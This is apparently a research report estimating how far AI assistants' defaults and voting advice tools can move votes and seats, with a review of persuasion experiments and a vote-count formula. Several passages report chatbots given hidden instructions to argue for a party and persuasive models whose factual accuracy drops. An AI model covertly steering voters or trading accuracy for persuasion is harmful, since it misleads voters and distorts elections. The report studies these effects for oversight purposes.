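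Unlike the other timing experiments, *The power of alignment* (Ioannidis, 2025), which tested a Cypriot VAA before the 2021 parliamentary election, found no shift in voting intentions towards parties closer to the users' views. But the share who intended to vote rose by as much as 10 percentage points. The lack of a shift may be partly because Ioannidis asked which party people would vote for, while the other experiments used ratings from 0 to 10, which can pick up smaller changes. The rise in intended turnout is harder to explain. Intentions stated minutes after seeing a result may not last until election day, and the British panel, which asked people after the election whether they had voted, found no effect on turnout.

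### Coming first instead of second

*Quality Not Quantity* (Frese, Hix and Lachat, 2025) studied a less familiar VAA, EuroMPmatch, which compares users' answers with how members of the European Parliament voted. Before the June 2024 European Parliament elections, the researchers surveyed 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France and sent a random half to the tool. This was the largest encouragement experiment on a VAA up to then. Sending people to the tool had no significant effect on turnout, political knowledge or vote switching. About 18% of each group changed party.

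The researchers then applied a regression discontinuity design to the agreement scores that EuroMPmatch had shown each user. One more percentage point of agreement with a party should normally have little effect on a user's vote, but sometimes it moves the party from second place to first. If the party's chance of getting the user's vote jumps at that point, the ranking must have caused the jump, because the user's real agreement with the party has barely changed.

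Ranking first gave a party an advantage of 2 to 6 points, depending on how the researchers defined the vote and whether they looked at national or European parties. They found no jumps when they repeated the calculation with false thresholds in the control group. The advantage was largest when the two leading parties differed clearly in ideology. In this comparison too, the researchers found an effect only when they took the advice into account.

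These estimates are less secure than the sample size suggests. They lose statistical significance when the analysis includes only parties within about half the original distance from the threshold. They also measure the gap between the first- and second-ranked parties, rather than the effect of advice compared with no advice. If the VAA draws some votes away from the second-ranked party, the gap will overstate the first-ranked party's gain. Hix helped to develop EuroMPmatch, though the researchers registered their main analyses before collecting data.

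However, this comparison is unusually relevant to judging defaults, because it covers the close cases in which a different matching rule or answer scale could change a voter's top match.

Germann, Mendez and colleagues (2026) directly compared two settings of a Welsh VAA in *Improving issue representation with candidate-level voting advice applications*. Before the 2021 Welsh Parliament election, the VAA randomly showed users either a ranking of parties or a ranking of the individual candidates in their constituency. The two rankings put different parties first for 30% of users. Users who saw the candidate ranking came to prefer candidates closer to their own views than users who saw the party ranking did. Everyone in the experiment got advice, so the difference came from the designer's choice of ranking. Estimating a default's influence requires the same kind of comparison, although this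 experiment recorded how likely people said they were to vote for each candidate, not how they voted.

### What happened when Swiss cantons introduced smartvote

The studies discussed so far all rely on what people say about their votes, but Benesch and colleagues used official results. Swiss cantons introduced smartvote for their parliamentary elections at different times from 2003 onwards, so the researchers could compare changes in voting between cantons that had just adopted it and cantons that hadn't. Their data cover 135 elections in 23 cantons between 1995 and 2018. The method assumes that the cantons would have followed similar trends without smartvote, which is hard to verify with so few elections in each.

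Swiss ballots can reveal small changes in behaviour because voters can either hand in a party's printed list unchanged or alter it by striking out names, adding candidates from other parties or entering a favourite twice. After smartvote arrived, the share of altered ballots rose by 2.0 percentage points, and the share of votes for candidates added from other parties' lists rose by 2.5. Both results narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold, so they are suggestive but not conclusive.

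In a typical canton, smartvote issued about 17 recommendations for every 100 voters. If every additional altered ballot came from a different user, roughly one user in eight began altering the ballot because of the tool. That share is larger than any experiment suggests for switching parties, but adding one name from another list is a much smaller change.

No party gained significantly. The centre-right FDP collected more votes from other parties' supporters but lost votes from its own unaltered lists. Benesch and colleagues describe the exchange among the main parties as a zero-sum game, in which shifts in votes largely offset one another. Smartvote ranks candidates without regard to party, so there is no obvious reason for one party to benefit.

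However, this method would probably miss a gain of realistic size. If 17% of voters used smartvote and 3% of those users switched to a new party on its advice, a party that attracted all of them would gain only half a percentage point. The margin of error for turnout, the outcome the researchers measured best, was about 1.3 points either way. So the study shows that smartvote did not greatly change any party's vote share, but it can't rule out the small shifts that decide a close election.

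### A range for the follow rate

For a VAA used in the last two weeks of a campaign, a defensible follow rate is 1% to 5% of all users. This means that of 1,000 users, 10 to 50 vote for the party at the top of their list because the tool ranked it first. The bottom of the range is about half the British estimate of 1.6%, rounded up, to allow for ordinary users being less attentive than paid ones. The top is a little below the largest estimate by Frese and colleagues, which may include votes that the runner-up lost.

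Within that range, about 2% is a sensible central figure where voters have strong reasons to vote tactically, as in Britain, and about 3% under proportional representation. These are judgments, since nobody has yet run an experiment like the British one in a country where VAAs are popular. An analyst should also calculate the result with a follow rate of zero, because the British interval for actual votes includes zero.

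If the number of undecided users is known, it is better to estimate their follow rate separately. A rate of 3% to 7% is reasonable for them. The upper end is based on the British estimate of 6.7%, and the lower end halves that to allow for inattention. For decided users the best estimate is close to zero, so applying the higher rate to everyone would seriously overstate the effect. An election in which half the users are undecided would have about twice the overall follow rate of one in which a quarter are.

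In Britain, the effect on votes seems to have more than halved in under two weeks. People who ask for advice while filling in the ballot have no time to forget it, so the immediate figure of 3.7% may be more accurate for them.

The range applies to people rather than sessions, and covers which party they choose. For turnout, the best assumption is that the advice has no effect. The range includes voters who were about to leave a party but stayed because of the advice, since their votes depended on it as much as the votes of people who switched. It excludes the effect of anything an adviser adds to the recommendation, such as arguments for a party, which a VAA rarely offers but a chatbot easily can.

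All of these studies tested tools that tried to match users with parties they agreed with. A biased adviser would sometimes recommend a party that fits the voter badly, and voters may be less willing to follow such advice. *Beyond Average Effects*, by Ioannidis, Mendez and Triga, reports evidence from experiments in five countries that clear, high-quality matches move people more than ambiguous ones. Match quality matters most when the advice contradicts what a voter already prefers. A default that shifts recommendations between two parties that match a voter almost equally well could therefore have a follow rate within the range, while one that sends left-wing voters to a right-wing party would probably fall below it.

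## How far conversations with AI move votes

A voting advice application (VAA) only shows users a ranking, while a chatbot can also give reasons for a recommendation, answer objections and argue for a party. Experiments on political conversations with AI have found effects ranging from zero to more than 10 percentage points, and much of the difference depends on what the researchers instructed the model to do. The largest effects come from models instructed to persuade, which ordinary assistants normally aren't. None of these experiments gave voters a chatbot's party recommendation and then checked whether they followed it, so any estimate of how often voters would do so has to rely on related evidence.

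### When researchers tell the model to persuade

The largest study measured opinions on policy, not votes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's side compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the one experiment with a follow-up, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

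How a model was trained affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, but the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI presumably didn't make that update to change the model's political persuasiveness, so a company can change how persuasive its assistant is without meaning to. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the arguments to each user never added more than a point.

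The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Accuracy may fall because a model that makes 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones. The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people, because a model told to make up facts made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

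Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates in a study published in Nature in December 2025. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that brief chats moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. According to Particle News' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*, the attitudes and voting intentions of voters in Canada and Poland who opposed the chatbot's candidate changed by around ten percentage points. In the US, where about 2,300 people took part before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved potential Trump voters about four times as far as a typical ad.

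*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the average ad in the 2020 presidential race moved vote choice by 0.8 points. An effect four times as large would be three or four points. The US effect was probably smaller than in Canada and Poland because most Americans had already made up their minds about two very well-known candidates.

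*The Levers of Political Persuasion* tested nothing more recent than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are now old models, and newer ones may well be more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found, across 18,978 conversations in four experiments, that AI was more persuasive than human experts with strong incentives to win, including elite debaters. If an assistant's defaults have little effect on votes, an inability to persuade won't be the reason.

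### When the model leans but has no orders to persuade

An assistant may favour one side even when it has no instructions to win voters over. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 695 registered US voters exchange five messages with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. All three models favoured Biden without being told to persuade anyone. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Compared with 240 people who wrote down their own thoughts instead, they moved 1.5 to 2.3 points towards Biden, depending on the model. The researchers did not follow up with participants later.

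The best-known result from this experiment is larger, a rise in Biden's lead from 0.7 to 4.6 points among people who talked to a model. But that comparison leaves out the control group. It also counts anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so an undecided participant who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote to his lead.

It also isn't clear that the models' lean caused the shift. GPT-4 Turbo favoured Biden least and had the largest average effect, while Llama 3 favoured Biden most and had the smallest. Among participants who started neutral, however, the order of the effects was reversed. Potter and colleagues describe the control group as additional data collected to rule out other explanations, so they may not have randomly assigned people to the two groups.

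In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) deliberately biased a model without telling users. The 299 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They discussed obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and then divided a city's spare funds among four services. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. About half of those who talked to a biased version noticed the bias, but it seemed to influence them just as much as those who didn't.

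The biased versions used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, with the conservative version, for example, talking more about safety and security. Such differences in emphasis are a plausible way for an assistant's defaults to influence users who ask for plain information. But the experiment measured opinions and budgets immediately after the chats, not votes, and the biased versions had been explicitly instructed to take a side.

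The experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues is the best evidence on defaults because it separates the effect of a model's own lean from the effect of instructions to argue a side. They measured the political positions of 43 models and picked those that leaned furthest left or right on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Then 1,523 Americans said whether they supported a proposal on each topic, in most cases after a three-minute chat with a model. In some chats, the model had hidden instructions to argue its side. In others, the same models were instructed only to stay on topic and behave naturally. For comparison, some participants chatted with a model instructed to present both sides, or didn't chat at all.

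The models instructed to argue for a side moved people 10.6 points further towards that side than the models without those instructions, which had no detectable effect (−0.2 points).

Aldahoul and colleagues report an odds ratio interval of 0.82 to 1.17 for that null result. They give their other results both as odds ratios and in points, and converting the interval at the same rate gives roughly −1.8 to +1.4 points. A model's own lean could therefore still move about one user in a hundred. That is far less than the effect of deliberate persuasion, but not much less than the 1.6-point effect on votes in the British VAA experiment. The null result also conflicts less than it seems to with the 1.5 to 2.3 points that Potter and colleagues found.

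The unsteered models may have had no effect because they showed little of their political lean. Only 50% of their conversations ended on the model's side, compared with 60% when the model was instructed to argue. Aldahoul and colleagues also put real political questions from ChatGPT users to five newer models. Other models, acting as judges, rated between 64% and 80% of each model's replies as neutral, though liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones for all five.

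So an assistant can show a political leaning when it answers a questionnaire and still discuss an issue fairly evenly. That evenness is less reassuring when a voter asks which party to choose, because an answer that names only one party can't be balanced. Gemini's excess recommendations for the AfD in the German audit came in response to that kind of request.

### When the model is built to inform

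Researchers have also tested source-grounded guides, chatbots that answer election questions from a fixed, checked set of documents. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested a chatbot of the same name before California's November 2024 referendums on the minimum wage, rent control and penalties for theft and drug crimes. In October, 1,463 Californians answered questions about one of the proposals, using either the chatbot or the official voter guide it drew on.

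On in-depth questions, BallotBot users scored 13.7 percentage points higher than the other group, a relative improvement of 18%, and were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. A week later, both groups did equally well on a similar quiz without either source to consult. BallotBot seems to have helped people find answers more than remember them, so any effect on votes may depend on people using it while they fill in the ballot.

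After the election, Ash and colleagues found no clear effect of BallotBot on whether people said they had voted or on how often they had voted yes. But only 913 people answered that survey, about 450 in each group, so chance alone could move the share voting yes by six or seven points either way. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as that of a voting advice application. BallotBot also didn't recommend a vote. If it switched as many people to yes as to no, the average would stay the same.

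A second guide, which used data from the nonpartisan website Ballotpedia, may have changed some voters' choices. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. The comparison group used whatever information source they preferred, which is closer to what people would do without the guide. Those who used the guide reported a closer fit between their policy preferences and the candidates they chose. Unless the guide changed their policy preferences, some of them must have chosen candidates they wouldn't have chosen otherwise. Stanford Impact Labs doesn't say how large the improvement was.

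*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), the journal article on the same experiment, reports that users also had a stronger intention to vote. This is weak evidence that more of them voted, because BallotBot had no clear effect on reported turnout after the election, and neither did the British VAA. The best assumption is that chatbots, like VAAs, don't change turnout.

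Tools that give the user a verdict may have a stronger effect than guides that only inform. *The role of vote advice application in direct-democratic opinion formation* reports a Swiss experiment on an energy referendum. Users whose voting advice application favoured a yes vote were more likely to intend to vote yes afterwards, even when the researchers accounted for their original intentions. But the study compared only people who used the tool, and their results reflected their own opinions, so it can't show how much of the change the verdict caused.

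### What changes when voters ask for advice themselves

#### Attention

Getting people's attention may be the biggest obstacle to political persuasion outside experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long conversations full of information are the most persuasive, and that few people may want to have them. A campaign that builds a persuasive chatbot has to get voters to talk to it, but whoever sets an assistant's defaults does not, because people who want advice start the conversation.

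It is uncertain how long voters would keep talking to an assistant. Participants in the British experiments earned their fee after two exchanges but continued for seven on average. But Aldahoul and colleagues recorded 391 chats in which the participant typed nothing and waited for the three minutes to pass. Ash and colleagues gave everyone a link to their assigned source and sent a reminder, but only about 13% opened it in the week between the first two surveys. A voter who asks an assistant whom to vote for may read one answer and stop, which gives the assistant much less opportunity to persuade them than a nine-minute debate would.

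People who ask for advice may also be easier to influence than the average participant. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Los Angeles woman whom Claude advised to vote for the incumbent mayor had been torn over that race and wanted to keep the Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the general election. A single case can't show whether the advice changed her vote, but she was undecided, as were the voters who accounted for nearly all of the VAA's effect on votes in Britain.

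#### Competing messages

In most of these experiments, people heard from one chatbot and gave their opinion immediately. During a campaign, they also hear from parties, journalists and friends. Lin and colleagues' pro-Trump chatbots won over some Harris supporters, and their pro-Harris chatbots won over some Trump supporters, so rival campaigns with equally persuasive chatbots might largely cancel out each other's effects.

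A default is harder to offset in this way because it affects everyone who uses the same assistant. A party can buy more ads, but it can't put its own chatbot into a voter's private conversation with ChatGPT. The voter would have to ask another assistant or come across the other side's arguments elsewhere. Voters who ask while filling in the ballot will have little time for either.

#### Stated opinions and actual votes

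A three-point shift on a scale from 0 to 100 does not mean that 3% of people change their vote. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, Trump supporters gave Biden an average of 8.1 points before the chat and 10.6 afterwards, and only 4.2% of them stopped favouring Trump. Changes in policy opinions are even weaker evidence of changed votes, since a voter can change their mind about rent control without changing party.

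But conversations with AI can affect what people do as well as what they say. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that people signed petitions more often after a chatbot argued for signing than after a chat about a neutral topic. The effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing. However, signing a petition takes seconds, and people could do it while the arguments were still fresh. Switching parties means giving up the one they had preferred, and they may not vote until weeks after the conversation.

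#### Trust

Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew the AI would try to persuade them. Someone who asks a familiar assistant for help is probably less on guard. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* supports this indirectly, since ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

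Studies agree less on whether trust in AI makes people easier to influence. Potter and colleagues found that participants who were more excited than concerned about AI moved 2.6 points towards Biden, compared with 1.0 for the others. Aldahoul and colleagues found that neither trust in language models nor familiarity with them made a significant difference.

None of these experiments followed people who used the same assistant for months. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that small shifts could build up if people keep returning to the same source, but they present this as an open question. The shifts could also fade between conversations, as most effects of campaign messages do.

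### Does a conversation move more votes than a ranked list?

The table compares these results with those of the British VAA experiment by Germann and colleagues. The studies measured different outcomes, so the figures can't simply be ranked by size.

| What people used | What researchers measured | Right afterwards | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked list, UK | Voting for the top party | +3.7 points | +1.6 points after the election |
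| Model arguing for a candidate, Canada and Poland (Particle News) | Attitudes and voting intentions | About 10 points | – |
| Model arguing for a policy (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Agreement, 0 to 100 | +9.4 points | About 40% of the effect left after a month |
| Model with its own lean, candidates (Potter and colleagues) | Preference for Biden, 0 to 100 | +1.5 to +2.3 points | – |
| Model with its own lean, policies (Aldahoul and colleagues) | Support for the model's side | −0.2 points | – |
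| BallotBot (Ash and colleagues) | Voting yes | – | No clear effect after the election |

A conversation can move more or fewer votes than a ranked list, depending on what the assistant does. If the assistant only describes the parties fairly, it should move fewer votes towards any one party than the list does, and the best estimate of the net shift is zero. Some users will still change their minds, but there is no reason to expect them all to move in the same direction.

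An assistant that names a party and gives reasons should move somewhat more votes than a list. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A chatbot can also consider which candidates can win, as Claude did in Los Angeles. This might help it lose fewer voters to tactical voting, which seems to have weakened the British VAA's effect.

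There are also reasons to expect a smaller difference. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Voters can also see which answers produced their ranking on a voting advice application, whereas a chatbot's recommendation may come with caveats or reasons they don't believe.

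A reasonable follow rate for an assistant that names a party is therefore 1% to 7%, with 3% as the central figure. The lower limit is the same as for VAAs, and the upper limit is the 5% for VAAs raised by about half to allow for the advantage of conversation. The central figure is the same as for VAAs under proportional representation, because the evidence for a higher rate is still mostly indirect. Nobody has measured this rate directly, so an analyst should also run the calculation with zero. Researchers could measure it by repeating the British experiment with a chatbot.

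These figures don't cover an assistant with secret instructions to argue for a party. For such an assistant, the ten-point effect in Canada and Poland is a sensible worst-case estimate for people who ask just before they vote. If that effect faded as quickly as the effect on policy opinions did, about four points would be left after a month. Both figures would be lower for candidates whom voters already know as well as they knew Trump and Harris.

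Such an assistant might also win over voters whom a biased ranking couldn't, because it can argue for a party that matches their views poorly. In the British experiments, people who initially disagreed with the model's position moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for everyone, partly because people who already agreed had less room to move. Party loyalty may limit this effect, since Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when a model argued against their own party. They had predicted no such difference, and their pilot study had suggested the opposite, so they want the result replicated before anyone relies on it.

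## Estimating the votes and seats a default can move

An analyst can estimate how many votes a default moves by multiplying the number of voters who ask an assistant for advice, the rate at which they follow it and the amount the default changes its recommendations. With the rates of asking and following that current evidence supports, the estimate is about one vote in 7,000. It would be hundreds of times larger if half of all voters asked, a fifth of those followed the advice and a company deliberately steered it.

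### The formula

Suppose a company can choose between default A and default B. By choosing A, it moves this many votes to party j:

votes moved = N × u × f × (qA − qB)

N is the number of people who vote, u is the reach and f is the follow rate. The advice shares qA and qB are the shares of advice-seekers to whom the assistant recommends party j under default A and default B, respectively.

If 10 million people vote, 10% of them ask an assistant how to vote, and 5% of those who ask vote as advised because of the advice, then the advice determines 50,000 votes. If the assistant recommends party j to 30% of users under default A and 20% under default B, then 15,000 of those votes go to j under A and 10,000 under B. The choice of default therefore changes j's total by 5,000 votes, or 0.05% of all votes. In a proportional parliament with 150 seats, one seat takes about 66,667 votes, so 5,000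 votes amount to less than a tenth of a seat.

The table repeats the calculation for other inputs, always with 10 million voters and 150 seats.

| Case | Reach | Follow rate | Gap in advice share | Votes moved | Share of the vote | Seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British reach today | 4.5% | 3% | 10 points | 1,350 | 0.01 points | 0.02 |
| Modest use | 10% | 5% | 10 points | 5,000 | 0.05 points | 0.08 |
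| British reach with steering | 4.5% | 10% | 50 points | 22,500 | 0.2 points | 0.3 |
| Heavy use | 50% | 20% | 10 points | 100,000 | 1 point | 1.5 |
| Heavy use with steering | 50% | 20% | 50 points | 500,000 | 5 points | 7.5 |

### Measurements and assumptions behind the figures

The "British reach today" row relies most on measured inputs, but they come from different countries. The 4.5% comes from a British survey, and the 10-point gap comes from the German audit of a single Gemini model. The 3% follow rate is a judgment based on experiments with voting advice applications (VAAs) and persuasive chatbots.

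Modest use is about the most that present evidence supports for an assistant that isn't trying to persuade anyone. Reach at the top of the British range (7%) and a follow rate at the top of its range (also 7%) give 4,900 votes.

The heavy-use rows are hypothetical. Half the electorate might one day ask chatbots for advice, since more than half of voters already use a VAA in several countries. But no experiment supports a follow rate of 20%. Even chatbots instructed to argue for a candidate moved people in Canada and Poland by only about ten points. The 50-point gap is also an assumption. For example, an assistant that now names a party for 20% of its users would have to name it for 70%, and many of them would presumably notice that the advice didn't fit.

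The formula multiplies its inputs, so their errors multiply too. If reach, follow rate and gap are each overestimated by a factor of two, the estimate will be eight times the true figure.

An earlier estimate for search engines shows how this can go wrong. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, which reports five experiments in two countries, found that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. To estimate the largest winning margin a search engine could overturn, it proposed multiplying the share of voters who are undecided and online by the share of that group whom rankings could sway. Smithsonian Magazine gives an example in which 80% of voters are online, 10% are undecided and search results sway 25% of those. That comes to 2% of all voters, or 200,000 people in an electorate of ten million, twice as many as in the heavy-use case.

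Two of those inputs are probably too high for an actual election. One is internet access, which overstates reach because many people who are online never look up the candidates. The other is the 25% figure, which is nearly four times the 6.7-point effect on undecided voters in the British VAA experiment. The ranking experiments also used deliberately biased rankings, so they can't show how biased real rankings are. In ProMarket, the search-engine researchers nevertheless write that Google has likely been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25% of the world's national elections. To support that, they would need the actual gap in rankings for each election, which the experiments don't provide.

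### Votes that the formula misses

The formula counts people who vote for party j because the assistant recommended it. It leaves out people who would have voted for j anyway but would have switched to a rival under default B. In a two-candidate race with the same follow rate for both candidates, including these people doubles the number of votes moved. With many parties, including them usually adds less, because most people who follow advice to vote for a rival would otherwise have voted for a party other than j.

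To compare two rankings, an analyst can use as the follow rate the advantage of 2 to 6 points that Frese and colleagues found for first place over second. This figure needs no correction because it already includes the votes the party would have lost by coming second.

When the alternative is an assistant that refuses to advise anyone, the formula instead overstates a party's gain. In the modest-use case, an assistant that named the AfD for 29% of its users would win it 14,500 votes, but another 35,500 people would follow advice to vote for other parties. If one in ten of them would otherwise have voted for the AfD, the party would lose 3,550 votes, leaving a net gain of 10,950.

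### From votes to winners and seats

If a candidate leads by 5,010,000 votes to 4,990,000, the lead is 20,000, but only 10,000 people need to switch to produce a tie, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. A default that moves 5,000 votes between two candidates therefore changes the margin by 10,000. A vote gained from a third party, or from someone who would have stayed at home, changes the margin by only one.

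A small shift in votes would have changed which party came first in the Dutch election of October 2025. D66 finished 29,668 votes ahead of the PVV, out of 10,571,990 valid votes, according to the official count in the government gazette (Staatscourant, *Model P 22-1, Proces-verbaal van het centraal stembureau met de uitslag*, 2025). The PVV would have come first if 14,835 D66 voters had chosen it instead, or if it had gained 29,669 votes from parties other than D66.

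In an electorate of that size, the modest-use case would give the PVV about 5,300 more votes, too few to come first even if all of them came from D66. The case with British reach and steering would give it about 23,800 more, enough if at least a quarter of them came from D66. Coming first wouldn't have changed the balance in parliament much, because both parties won 26 seats.

A much smaller shift could have moved a seat. The Netherlands first gives each party one seat for about every 70,480 votes, then hands out the remaining seats one at a time. Each goes to the party that would have the most votes per seat after receiving it. The last seat went to the Socialist Party (SP), with 66,528 votes per seat, while D66 would have had 66,320. If 564 SP voters had chosen D66 instead, D66 would have won that seat.

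A default rarely takes all its votes from one small party. If D66 had drawn its extra votes from every other party in proportion to their size, it would have needed about 4,700 to win the seat, fewer than the 5,300 in the modest-use case. The PVV would have needed about 29,300, so the same default tilted towards the PVV would not have moved a seat. When nobody knows how close each party will be to its next seat, a result of 0.08 seats is therefore best read as about a 1 in 13 chance of moving a seat.

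Electoral thresholds can greatly increase the effect of a small shift in votes. In Germany, parties normally need 5% of the national vote to enter the Bundestag. At the February 2025 election, the BSW won 2,472,947 votes and fell 9,529 votes short, according to a Bundestag committee paper (2025). With the BSW in parliament, the governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats would have had no majority.

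About 49.6 million people cast valid votes. To make up the difference, the BSW would have needed an advice share 3.8 points higher with the reach and follow rate of the modest-use case, or 14 points higher with the British figures. Atkinson and Saproza found that Gemini hardly ever recommended the BSW. A default that named it for about 4% of users could therefore have got it into parliament, but only if chatbots had more reach or a higher follow rate than present evidence suggests.

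The liberal FDP also missed the threshold, with 4.3%, according to *Press release no. 29/25 of 14. März 2025* (2025) from the Bundeswahlleiterin, Germany's federal election authority. It fell short by roughly a third of a million votes, and only a default on the scale of the heavy-use cases could have shifted that many votes to it.

### When voters use several assistants

With several assistants, the analyst applies the formula to each one and adds the results. Suppose three assistants give 60%, 25% and 15% of all the advice. If the largest names a party 10 points more often than the benchmark does, and the other two name it 10 points less often, the net gap is 6 − 2.5 − 1.5, or 2 points. In the modest-use case, the party then gains 1,000 votes, compared with 5,000 if all three named it 10 points more often.

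Before an audit, analysts don't know which way each assistant leans, but they can still estimate how much the leanings will offset one another, using a measure of market concentration. The effective number of advisers is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each assistant's share of the advice. With the shares in this example (60%, 25% and 15%), it is 1 ÷ (0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225), or about 2.2. If each assistant typically leans by 10 points and their leanings are independent, the net gap will typically be 10 ÷ √2.2, or about 6.7 points. With four equally popular assistants, it would be 5 points.

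But the three assistants' leanings may not be independent. If they correlate at 0.5, the typical net gap rises from 6.7 points to 8.5, most of the way back to the gap from a single assistant. The Dutch audit is a reason to expect a strong correlation, because all four chatbots together favoured the same two parties. Until audits of other elections find assistants leaning in different directions, it is safer to treat them as little more than one adviser.

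When one company rewrites its system prompt, the estimate includes only that company's users. When a source that several assistants rely on changes, the estimate includes the users of all those assistants.

Offsetting protects the election result more than it protects individual voters. If one assistant wrongly steers a voter to the left and another wrongly steers a different voter to the right, the errors cancel out in the vote totals, but both voters have received bad advice.

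A voter can partly guard against this by asking several assistants. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often a user will see independent advisers disagree, even when most are right. With three such assistants, each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the voter would see a disagreement in 48% of cases. The majority would be right 90% of the time, and all three would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

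If the three always made the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and all three would be wrong in one case in five. The voter couldn't tell this agreement from agreement on a correct answer. Sasahara and colleagues cite measurements in which leading models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 38% of multiple-choice benchmark questions. So the models don't always give the same answers, but those figures don't show how often they are wrong together, especially about political parties.

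### Why a small bloc looks powerful in theory

Some theories of voting power imply that even a tiny default effect would decide most elections. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose considered a bloc of people who all vote the same way while everyone else votes as if tossing a coin. The margin among n other voters has a standard deviation of √n votes, and the bloc decides the result whenever that margin is smaller than the bloc. A bloc of √n voters does so about 68% of the time, because the margin is approximately normally distributed and falls within one standard deviation of its average that often.

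On these assumptions, the standard deviation of the margin in an electorate of 10 million is √n, or about 3,162 votes (0.03% of voters). Moving 5,000 votes, as in the modest-use case, would change the margin by 10,000, more than three standard deviations, so the favoured candidate would win 99.9% of elections instead of half.

Real elections don't fit the coin-flip model, which *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested against American and European results. The model predicts that percentage margins shrink with the square root of the electorate, so a state with four times as many voters should have margins half as large. In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting curve implied margins only about a fifth smaller. Margins in state legislative, congressional and European national elections were also only weakly related to the size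 of the electorate.

The model fails because voters don't decide independently. A recession or scandal moves millions of people in the same direction, so their choices don't average out even in a large electorate. Gelman and colleagues checked this by removing the national swings from the presidential data and shuffling congressional districts at random into imaginary states. The square-root pattern then appeared almost exactly.

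A more realistic calculation starts from a forecast. Suppose forecasters expect two candidates to tie, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Penrose's bloc of 3,162 voters would then decide the election about 0.4% of the time instead of 68%. The chance that a default turns defeat into victory for the candidate it favours would be:

| Case | Votes moved | Chance of changing the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
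| British reach today | 1,350 | 0.2% |
| Modest use | 5,000 | 0.7% |
| Heavy use | 100,000 | 13% |
| Heavy use with steering | 500,000 | 45% |

These chances are for a race forecast to be tied, and they would be lower if one candidate had a clear lead in the forecast. They depend on the share of votes moved and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. A default that moves 0.05% of the vote is about as likely to decide an election in a country of one million voters as in one of 50 million.

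### When many voters copy the same mistake

Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem gives another reason to worry about a shared adviser. If voters choosing between a right and a wrong option are each more likely to be right than wrong, and they err independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision. Among 101 such voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

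Now suppose 20 of the 101 voters copy an adviser who is wrong. The correct side needs 51 votes from the remaining 81 voters, of whom about 49 will be right on average, so the majority is right only about 33% of the time.

Even a good adviser can do harm this way. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the group almost always decides correctly when the adviser is right, and about a third of the time when it is wrong. Overall, the majority is right about 93% of the time, down from 98%, even though the average voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. If the 20 had each consulted a different adviser, all equally good and erring independently, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. A single shared adviser would have to be right about 97% of the time to avoid making the majority less accurate.

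When enough voters copy a wrong adviser, a larger electorate makes the wrong result more likely. If 20 of every 100 voters copy the adviser and the other 80 split about 48 to 32 in favor of the right option, the wrong option wins 52 to 48. In a group of 101, the right option still wins by chance a third of the time, but among millions of voters it almost never does. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives the general condition. A very large group is sure to decide correctly only if the share who copy is below Δp ÷ (1 + Δp), where Δp is a voter's chance of choosing the right option minus the chance of choosing the wrong one. For voters who are right 60% of the time, Δp is 0.2 and the limit is about 17%.

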